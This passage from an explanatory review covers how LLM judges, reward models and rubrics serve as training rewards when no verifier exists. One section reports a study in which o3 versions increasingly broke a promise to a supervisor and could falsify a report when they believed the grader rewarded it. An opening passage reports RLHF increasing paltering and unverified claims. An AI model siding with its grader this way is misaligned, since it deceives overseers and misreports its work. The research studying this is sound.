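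*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off in the language of responses. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on a marketplace benchmark: empty rhetoric, vague hedging, unverified claims, and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements). On a political neutrality benchmark, the four increased by 4% to 10%.

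### Two right answers, one preferred

A judge can also harm a policy without choosing a wrong answer. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) studied pairs of responses that both had the right answer but differed in whether they backtracked, meaning they stopped to question or revise an earlier step. They took 50 competition problems from MATH and 50 questions from LiveBench, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles. For each question, they sampled ten responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, discarded the wrong ones, and picked one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro then chose between the two, following either the labelling instructions from an early RLHF project or a short request to pick the better response.

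| Pair | Instructions | Prefers no backtracking, MATH (%) | Prefers no backtracking, LiveBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Standard | 78 | 52 |
| Longest with backtracking, shortest without | Short | 94 | 70 |
| Shortest with backtracking, shortest without | Standard | 72 | 56 |
| Shortest with backtracking, shortest without | Short | 78 | 70 |

Taking the shortest response of each kind reduced the difference in length, and the preference mostly remained, so the judge was not just choosing the shorter text. The 52% and 56% figures each come from at most 50 pairs, so they are weak evidence of any preference. The results on MATH are clearer.

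The judge's choice is reasonable for each pair, since a reader who knows that both answers are right has little use for the detour. But backtracking also catches errors, and these pairs leave out the problems on which it made the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Suppose that a policy with the habit solves every problem that a direct policy solves, plus a further share $g$ of all problems. Suppose also that the judge always prefers a right answer to a wrong one, but prefers the direct response in a share $d$ of the pairs where both are right or both are wrong. The direct response then wins a share $d(1-g)$ of all comparisons, which is more than half whenever

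$$g < 1 - \frac{1}{2d}$$

For $d = 0.78$, backtracking loses overall unless it raises the share of problems solved by at least 36 percentage points. The threshold is 47 points for $d = 0.94$ and 11 points for $d = 0.56$. A training method that ranks the two habits by their wins could therefore suppress backtracking even when it greatly improves accuracy. As in the voting argument about partial credit, this assumes that the model applies one habit to every problem. It also assumes that the judge penalizes backtracking as much when both answers are wrong, which the experiment did not test.

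A verifier would score the two right answers equally, so it wouldn't penalise backtracking. Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer could tell labellers to favour backtracking, but only after learning from another source that it is useful. They measured the judge's preferences without training a policy on them, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

### How often judges pick the right answer

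How much is lost depends on how often the judge fails to recognise a right answer. In 2024, GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench, a new set of pairs with one correct and one incorrect response to a difficult question. In *OpenDeepThink*'s 2026 test on pairs of programs, a model judge chose the working program 86.2% of the time.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether a reward model scores the best response to a prompt above several alternatives. Leading models from the first version of the benchmark scored at least 20 points lower on the second. They got less than 70% of the mathematics items right, and less than 40% of the items about following precise instructions. A random guess among several responses is right less than half the time, so these figures aren't directly comparable with accuracy on pairs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which records results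 for 188 systems, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

Newer judges can do much better on other material. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested recent models on about 250 true-or-false verdicts each. With the basic prompt, six of them were right between 94.8% and 100% of the time, and GPT-5.5 made no errors. A longer prompt lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3%, mostly because it rejected items it should have accepted, but raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 94.8% to 98.0%. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the prompt and the items, and a developer who changes either has to measure it again.

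Some benchmarks for judges contain no ground truth. The labels in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which covers text and images, record what experts preferred. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' choices in 66–75% of pairs, and people matched them in more than 90%. A judge could score well by matching the experts' preferences, and the score wouldn't measure how often it can tell a true answer from a false one.

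Judges tend to err in the same direction. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed responses that were assertive, long, or in agreement with the user's views. The backtracking experiment shows that visible self-correction can count against a response. A policy can change these features more easily than it can learn to solve harder problems, so training on the judge's preferences may change them first.

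### Why an accurate judge can be a poor teacher

A developer usually measures a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, but training changes the responses the judge has to compare. Suppose a tenth of a policy's wrong answers are polished and the rest are plain. If the judge picks the right answer over a plain wrong one 95% of the time, but over a polished wrong one only 45% of the time, its overall accuracy is 90%. If training then makes every wrong answer polished, its accuracy on the policy's new responses falls to 45%, even though it would still score 90% on the original pairs. The judge's labels now push the policy slightly away from right answers.

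Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identify another reason, which applies even to a judge that never ranks two responses in the wrong order. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference, which one can summarise by the *reward variance* over the policy's own responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

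Suppose a reward model gives every right solution to the pen problem 0.501 and every wrong one 0.500. It orders every right–wrong pair correctly, but the gap between the two scores is a thousandth of a verifier's, so the policy's first step is also a thousandth as large before any rescaling. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. In that proof, the inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than all others,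 so the policy quickly learns to produce it.

The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the ground truth. All the rewards were on a common scale, so low variance means that a reward model separates this policy's responses less well than it separates other responses. The table shows four of the seven rewards.

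| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses (%) | Accuracy on existing data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from pairs of the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Learned from existing pairs | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| True order, differences reduced | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| The "truth" itself | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward with reduced differences raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. In the first passes through the data, one learned reward model did better than training with the true reward directly. In the second row, the learned model with the best accuracy on existing data had the worst accuracy on the responses it would actually have to score, so relying on existing benchmarks is risky. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51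 with accuracy on existing data. These correlations cover only a few reward models, including the one the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative value doesn't mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a separate test with published reward models, training on the model with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but it did not produce the largest gain in true reward because the model was inaccurate.

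Whether the size of the gaps between a judge's scores matters depends on how a developer uses the judge. Picking the best of several responses requires only their order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for that use. DPO on pairs labelled by the judge also uses only the order, so small gaps can't slow it down. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which undoes a uniform reduction of the gaps but also magnifies gaps that are only noise. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that the implications of their theory held in experiments with GRPO.

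### Models that side with the grader

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes without any notion of a judge, because training reinforces whatever scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for something more specific, called *reward-seeking*, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary behaviour reveals little about reward-seeking, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader acts like one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

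The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader rewarded some behaviour $f$ and another party, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two preferences. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how models behaved, so the copies could not just imitate them. Both copies then did the same tasks. Let $p_1$ be how often the model does $f$ after learning that the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $p_2$ how often it does $f$ after learning the reverse. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

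$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the work only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On the log-odds scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. It grew similarly in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

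The trend also appeared in choices unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, while results for conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues also examined whether later versions had absorbed the documents better or recalled them more often during longer reasoning, and found that neither accounted for the change.

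Two open models showed a similar pattern after learning to cheat on tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

The invented documents described an automatic grader that scores code in training with verifiable rewards, so these results don't suggest that a verifier prevents the tendency to follow the grader. If the verifier is always right, the tendency does no harm on those tasks, because any answer that satisfies the verifier is correct. But a model with this tendency could behave quite differently once a fallible judge does the grading, and its accuracy on the verified tasks couldn't be used to predict the change.

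### Judges that reason, and judges trained on verified pairs

These failures come from particular judges, and better judges can narrow the gap. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that judges that write a critique before giving a verdict are typically better at choosing among responses than reward models that only output a score. Models also tend to judge better as they get better at reasoning, especially in mathematics and code. If that continues, part of the gap should close as models improve.

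*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the use of LLM judges to train policies. Policies trained with ordinary judges kept scoring higher with their training judge but began to score lower with a separate "gold-standard" judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored very high with the gold-standard judge too. Ordinary judges did not produce the same result even when given rubrics that the gold-standard judge had written. But the gold-standard judge was itself a model, so a high score could mean that the responses were better or that they misled both judges. A task with hidden correct answers would distinguish between these explanations.

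A judge's reasoning can also be wrong when its verdict is right. A guess between two responses is right half the time, and training on the verdict alone rewards those correct guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with people's and found that 20–30% of correct verdicts typically came with a flawed critique. The figure was 44% for a 7-billion-parameter judge. One judge correctly preferred an answer about the French Revolution because of its structure, when the real reason to prefer it was that the other answer contained historical errors. However, the comparison may count a valid criticism as flawed if the human critic didn't mention it.

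Wang and colleagues then gave a judge extra reward when its verdict was right and its main criticisms matched a person's. Two judges trained this way became more accurate than judges trained on verdicts alone. The correct verdict in these data was the one people preferred, so the experiment shows that the judges agreed more with people but does not show whether they recognised more true answers.

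A judge can learn correctness directly from pairs labelled by a verifier. The 14-billion-parameter judge in *Aletheia*, for example, learned from tested programs and reached 80.5% accuracy. A developer could use such a judge to label pairs for another policy, which would then learn from the verifier indirectly. The judge's accuracy could still fall as the policy's responses change, so the developer would need to check it on new responses with known answers and retrain it when necessary.

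Checking only a judge's verdicts would miss cases where it rejects a wrong solution because of an error that isn't there. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five data sets for a stricter test, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which long solutions were right and marked the errors in the others. The leading models tested varied widely in how well they found those errors, and on some data sets human experts did better than the best model.

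## Carrying the results to tasks without a verifier

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language model use consists of open-ended requests, such as advice, explanations and creative writing. To improve a model on these requests, a developer has to decide which results from mathematics and code still apply.

Training on checked answers has made models much better at mathematics and code. The case for using the same methods on stories, medical answers and research plans is that a capable judge can grade them in place of the verifier, so the same lessons about pairs, fresh responses and step labels should apply. This assumes that success is close to binary, that a good outcome usually comes from a sound process, that the judge's errors don't grow as the policy learns, and that one scale can rank all the responses to a prompt. Mathematics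 with known answers roughly meets all four conditions.

### Where mathematics is a special case

When preference pairs are built from right and wrong answers, little information is lost by not recording how much better the winner is. That omission can matter more in medicine, where one answer might leave out a minor side effect and another might recommend a dangerous dose. If labellers prefer the same better answer to each of them, the two pairs look alike unless the labellers also record how much better it is.

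Lanchantin and colleagues repeated their comparison of DPO and GRPO on chat, using 1,000 prompts from real conversations and a published reward model that scores each response. DPO used the scores only to pick the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, while GRPO used the scores themselves. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, the model's score rose from 27.8 to 38.2 with offline DPO, 50.4 with online DPO and 54.3 with GRPO. Online DPO did better than GRPO in the other three combinations of benchmark and judge. The advantage of training on fresh responses carried over from mathematics to chat, and ignoring the size of the gaps between scores did not consistently hurt results. But the scores came from a model built to rank responses, so DPO may have discarded little reliable information by ignoring their sizes.

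The link between outcome and process can be much weaker outside mathematics, as Uesato and colleagues warned. Most people with a cold, for example, recover whatever treatment they get. Suppose that 95% of patients recover after sound advice and 94% after unsound advice, and that a model gives each kind half the time. If recovery is the reward, GRPO's average advantage is +0.02 for sound advice and −0.02 for unsound advice. In the earlier mathematics example, the averages were +1.13 and −0.28. So the developer of a medical model may need process labels even if outcome labels were enough in mathematics.

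Motwani and colleagues found that a judge became less informative as the model learned. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction, using a judge that scored each story against a fixed rubric. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original did not consistently improve. In another test, they rewarded a single criterion for 200 steps, and stories kept improving on that criterion while their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. Zhang's experiment with weak tests for code showed no such decline.

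People also disagree about how to rank stories. Three professional annotators compared stories from the original model with stories from Motwani and colleagues' final trained model, and all three made the same choice on 70.8% of pairs. Each pair had two options, so two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average. Even a single judge may not use one scale. On a creative writing benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but scoring against a rubric, it gave the trained model 40.0 out of 100 and the original 40.8.

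### Rubric scores bring back a level

Rubrics like those that Mang and colleagues used for mathematics can also grade open-ended responses. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement. It distinguishes those that grade several dimensions of quality from those that reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model guided by a reference answer writes a rubric for each prompt. Each criterion has a weight and belongs to one of four categories. Essential criteria cover critical facts and safety checks, important ones cover key reasoning, optional ones cover style or extra depth, and pitfalls describe common mistakes. A judge then scores each response against the rubric, and the policy trains on the score.

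Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 3 for explaining the signs of a heart attack and 1 for being brief. A brief response that only tells them to call an ambulance scores 6 out of 9, or 0.67, while one that explains the signs but never mentions an ambulance scores 0.44. These scores show how much better the first response is, and they would also show if every response in a group was poor. Pairwise preferences would show only which response is better. But the size of the difference in scores depends on the weights chosen by whoever writes the rubric.

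GRPO still discards the level when it subtracts the group's mean, so a developer who wants the level to affect training has to use it before that step. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images, which are often only partly checkable. If a criterion has an exact target, such as a time shown on a clock, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The model isn't given the target, because it might copy the target instead of reading the response. For the remaining criteria, a judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

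Yu and colleagues then stretch the scores within each group so that small differences count, but a group that falls entirely on one side of a threshold stays on that side. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1, while scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.25 and 0.5. GRPO's normalisation alone would treat the two groups alike. A response gets no reward if its rescaled score on any essential criterion is below 0.5, so extra detail can't compensate for a critical failure.

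With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reward raised average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over a verifier's reward, depending on the training data. The benchmarks have reference answers, so the gain doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. However, for each method, Yu and colleagues reported the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, which makes such small differences less reliable.

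### Comparisons give up the level again

Comparing two stories is often easier than giving one story a number, so other methods go back to pairs. The main obstacle is the number of judgements, since comparing every pair in a group of eight responses takes 28. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how *Writing-Zero*, a method from 2025, reduces this to seven by picking one response at random and comparing each of the others with it.

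If every response has a score $s_i$ and a comparison measures the difference between two scores, the choice of reference doesn't matter. Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, gives

$$(s_i - s_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(s_j - s_{\mathrm{ref}}) = s_i - \bar s$$

where $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference's score and $\bar s$ is the group's average. The reference cancels out, but so does the level.

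The calculation fails if no single scale ranks the group. Suppose story A beats B because of its plot, B beats C because of its prose, and C beats A because it follows the request more closely. With A as the reference, C gets a positive reward and B a negative one. With B as the reference, A gets the positive reward and C the negative one. The random choice of reference then determines whether training makes C more or less likely. Comparing all three pairs would avoid this, because each story wins once and loses once, so none gets an advantage.

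Aggarwal and colleagues compared several ways of judging responses to chat prompts. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged its own responses during training, and GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 judged the results. The table gives win rates in percent, and those for AlpacaEval are corrected for length.

| How the judge scored responses | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
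|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Against one randomly chosen response | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| In all possible pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| In groups of three | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Judging all possible pairs beat scoring responses one at a time on every test. But the judge saw every pair in both orders, so each of the eight responses was judged 14 times, and averaging 14 judgements removes much of the noise in a single score. Comparing each response with one random other response took far fewer judgements and gained only 0.9 to 1.5 points over separate scoring. Scoring each response separately 14 times would show how much of the larger gain comes from comparison itself.

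### Criteria written for a comparison

The system that Jia and colleagues built, OpenRS, combines comparisons with rubrics. For each pair, an ordinary language model lists the differences between the two responses, writes weighted criteria about those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A set of general guidelines tells it how to choose and weight the criteria. The weighted average of the scores is the preference $s_{i,\mathrm{ref}}$ for response $i$ over the reference. The full reward is

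$$R_i = s_{i,\mathrm{ref}} + \gamma \sum_{c} \phi_c(i)$$

where $\phi_c(i)$ is +1 if the response meets checkable requirement $c$, such as a word limit, and −1 if it doesn't, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of these checks. The grades from −2 to 2 restore some information about the size of a difference, and the checks restore an absolute standard wherever one exists. In the benchmark tests, the system also judged every pair in both orders and recorded a tie when the two verdicts conflicted, so it didn't have to invent a winner.

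Writing the criteria after reading the responses makes the judge more accurate. With a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, OpenRS scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2, compared with 86.2 when the judge wrote the criteria from the prompt alone and 86.1 when it scored responses separately. But using different criteria for each pair could make cycles like the one between the three stories more common.

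In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train two 8-billion-parameter models, one that writes a rubric from the prompt and one that uses the rubric to choose between two responses. Both are rewarded when the choice matches a stored preference label, and they train in turns so that one stays fixed while the other learns. Average accuracy across judging benchmarks was 58.9% for an untrained model that did both jobs, 70.1% for an earlier system that learned by imitation, and 74.8% for the new system, Rubric-ARM.

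One test prompt asked whether a thumb war is violent. A competing judge preferred a detailed response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM chose correctly because it wrote a strict rule that the response must address thumb wars. However, its training labels record only which response was preferred, so it can't learn from them how much each criterion matters in absolute terms. If the people who labelled the data favoured long answers, a criterion asking for thoroughness would also earn reward. A developer can at least notice that criterion, because the rubric states it in words.

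### Adding one criterion at a time

Motwani and colleagues combined comparisons with a rubric that grows during training. Their judge is a frozen copy of the initial policy. This can work if a model recognises good stories more easily than it writes them, so they first tested whether it does. The model wrote several stories for each prompt and picked the best by comparing all pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the picks to single stories more than half the time, and did so more often as the number of stories per prompt increased.

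During training, the judge compares all pairs in a group of eight on one criterion at a time. For criterion $m$, each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$R_i^{(m)} = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} y_{i \succ j}^{(m)}$$

Here $y_{i \succ j}^{(m)}$ is 1 if the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ on that criterion and 0 otherwise. The 28 comparisons produce 28 wins, so the average reward is always 28/56 = 0.5, whether the stories are all excellent or all poor. If the judge ranks the stories consistently, the rewards are also evenly spaced, at 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on, however much the stories differ in quality. Adding the rewards for several criteria restores some partial credit, since a story that wins on every criterion then scores higher than one that wins on a few.

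Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, which is about how long it took for overall quality to begin falling in the single-criterion test. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With 13 criteria, each of the earlier ones has a weight of about 0.04.

The table separates the effects of comparisons and gradual criteria. FictionBench tests short fiction, and the win rates are against the original model. HealthBench tests answers to health questions, and its consensus subset uses only criteria that several medical professionals validated.

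| Reward | FictionBench win rate (%) | HealthBench gain (%) | Gain on consensus subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6 | – | – |
| Separate rubric for each question | – | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| Gradual criteria, absolute scores | 55.7 | 13.4 | 23.9 |
| Gradual criteria, comparisons | 73.9 | 14.6 | 25.4 |

For fiction, having the judge compare stories instead of giving absolute scores helped more than introducing the criteria gradually. Comparisons raised the win rate by 12 points with a fixed rubric and by 18 points with gradual criteria. Gradual criteria raised it by 4 points when the judge compared stories and lowered it by 2 points when the judge gave absolute scores. On HealthBench, gradual criteria produced most of the improvement over the fixed rubric, and comparisons added only 1.2 to 1.5 points.

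Motwani and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the criteria. A judge can consistently score whether an answer lists every side effect of a treatment without seeing a second answer, because that is nearly a factual question. Whether a story has a clear plot is more subjective. If that is right, the choice between scores and pairwise comparisons should depend on how well a judge can measure each criterion, and one task may call for both.

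The benefit of gradual criteria for fiction is less certain than the benefit of comparisons. Three random orders of the same criteria gave FictionBench win rates from 73.9% to 81.0%, a wider range than the 4 points that gradual criteria added. On a second fiction benchmark, the win rates ranged from 51.4% to 72.1%. On a third, which gives absolute scores, the fixed rubric with comparisons scored slightly higher than gradual criteria, at 82.0 against 80.9. Gradual criteria did help training last longer. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, progress stopped within a few hundred steps and the stories became more repetitive, while the full method kept improving past 1,000 steps.

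### Gains that people or programs confirm

The fiction results come from judges other than the one used to train the policy. GPT-5.2 judged the FictionBench comparisons, and Claude 4.5 Opus and DeepSeek V3.2 also preferred the trained model on another benchmark. This makes it less likely that the policy learned only the quirks of its training judge, although different models can favor the same style.

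The human evaluation is stronger evidence. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and, on average, preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. But they compared the trained model only with the original model, so the claim that comparisons work better than absolute scores still rests on model judges. On HealthBench, the 13 training criteria came from the benchmark's own scoring rubrics, so part of the 14.6% gain may come from training on the test's criteria.

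Xu and colleagues found that model judges and programmatic checks can give different results for the same training. They used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on pairs labelled by several systems. Models judge responses on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, while a program checks whether responses follow the instructions in IFEval.

| Source of the preference labels | Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, average | IFEval, average |
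|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 77.3 |
| Scalar reward model (Skywork) | 47.9 | 76.0 |
| Rubric writer and judge trained by imitation | 48.6 | 79.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 51.7 | 80.4 |
| Rubric-ARM, repeated rounds with new responses | 53.4 | 80.8 |

With labels from the scalar reward model, the judges' ratings rose by 6.9 points while the model became slightly worse at following checkable instructions. With Rubric-ARM, the judges' ratings rose by 10.7 points, but IFEval, which doesn't depend on a judge's opinion, rose by only 3.1. The benchmarks test different skills and use different scales, so the larger gain in the judges' ratings could still be real.

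OpenRS has a similar gap. Jia and colleagues trained one model with a scalar reward model and another with OpenRS, keeping everything else the same. Over five benchmarks, the first averaged 68.4 and the second 71.3. JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing, accounts for 72% of the difference. The OpenRS model also scored 0.7 points higher on IFEval, 4.2 higher on a harder instruction-following test, and 0.2 higher on short factual questions in Chinese, but 1.0 lower on EQ-Bench. Scoring responses separately with the same guidelines gave an average of 69.4, so comparing them helped here too, though about half of that advantage again came from JudgeMark-v2.

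### Judges and step models trained on mathematics

Mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to check are useful for testing judges, because researchers can still measure true accuracy afterwards. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with J1, which rewards a judge when its verdict matches a known label, in this case one supplied by a larger model. They then used the judge, without giving it reference answers, to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on 3,000 such problems. The table shows the policy's accuracy.

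| Source of the reward | Five mathematics competitions (%) | Physics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Rule-based verifier with reference answers | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Best scalar reward model | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| 32B judge without J1 training | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| 32B judge trained on a Llama model's responses | 41.1 | – |
| 32B judge trained on a larger Qwen model's responses | 40.4 | – |
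| 32B judge trained on the policy's own responses | 43.4 | 18.8 |

J1 training improved the result only when it used responses from the policy the judge would later score. The other two trained judges became more accurate on their own kinds of response, but the policy learned slightly less from them than from the untrained judge. These differences are only 1 to 3 points, so repeat runs would help confirm the pattern. They fit the evidence that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a weak predictor of how much a policy will learn from it.

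The judge without reference answers also outperformed the rule-based verifier that had them, mostly because the verifier couldn't recognise equivalent formulas. On problems with simple answers, the gap was much smaller. The policy reached 41.2% after training with the judge and 39.6% after training with the verifier. The judge's size also mattered. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged its own responses, the policy reached 38.8%, and giving that judge J1 training lowered the figure to 37.8%.

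A judge that makes moderately more mistakes can be a much worse source of reward. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems with complex answers, using two model-based verifiers that compared each answer with a reference. The better verifier matched human labels on 95.2% of a set of disputed answers, and training with it raised the model's average accuracy from 13.3% to 31.8%. The weaker one matched 82.7%, and training with it lowered accuracy to 9.5%. When the problems had simpler answers, the two verifiers led to nearly the same accuracy, 30.5% and 29.9%. Even within mathematics, a verifier that works well on easy cases can fail badly on harder ones.

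Training on mathematics problems alone improved the policy's performance in physics. This shows that the policy's skills carried over, but it doesn't reliably test whether the judge's skills did. The judge had trained partly on a collection that also covers physics, and it never scored a physics answer while the policy was learning. Physics problems also have right answers, so the result is weak evidence about essays or advice.

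Step reward models trained on mathematics seem to carry over poorly. *VersaPRM* (2025) found that existing ones performed badly in other subjects. On law questions with known answers, weighting the votes between sampled solutions with a mathematics step model improved on a plain majority vote by 1.3%, compared with 7.9% for a step model trained on reasoning from many subjects. Step labels were therefore useful outside mathematics, but the model needed training examples from the new subjects.

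Proofs in ordinary language have a clear standard of correctness but no program to apply it. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek trained a grader that lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Unlike pairwise preferences, these scores rate each proof on a fixed scale and allow partial credit. But a grader could give a bad proof the right score while describing an error that isn't there, so a second model checks whether the reported problems are real, and its verdict affects the grader's reward. As the model that writes the proofs improves, DeepSeek spends more computation on grading difficult new proofs and uses the results to retrain the grader. This addresses the assumption that the judge's errors stay the same while the policy learns, which fails most clearly in fiction. The method depends on proofs having errors that a second reader can confirm, and it is harder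 to say that a dull story has such errors.

### Training on both kinds of task

A developer usually wants one model that can solve problems and hold a conversation. Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with a verifier, on chat with a reward model, or on both. The table gives accuracy on two sets of competition problems and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as judge.

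| Training | Math500 (%) | AMC23 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 57.1 |

Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that neither kind of training transfers to the other. Yet training on mathematics seems to have helped a little with chat, since the Arena-Hard score rose by 7.1 points, about a third of the gain from training on chat. Some of Arena-Hard's prompts involve mathematics or code, which may explain the rise. Training on chat with the reward model's preferences lowered accuracy on Math500 by 12.4 points, even though the reward was not meant to discourage correct answers.

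Training on verified problems also raised the chat score of a model already trained on chat, from 50.4 to 62.3. The reverse order gave a similar score, but that run used 100,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000, so the extra data may account for some of the gain. Both figures come from a model judge, and responses tended to grow longer during chat training because the reward model favoured length. The effect on mathematics doesn't depend on a judge. When chat came last, the model's mathematics score lost its earlier gains and fell below its starting point. Mixing the two kinds of task in the same batches preserved 9.9 of the 11.3 points that training on mathematics alone had added.
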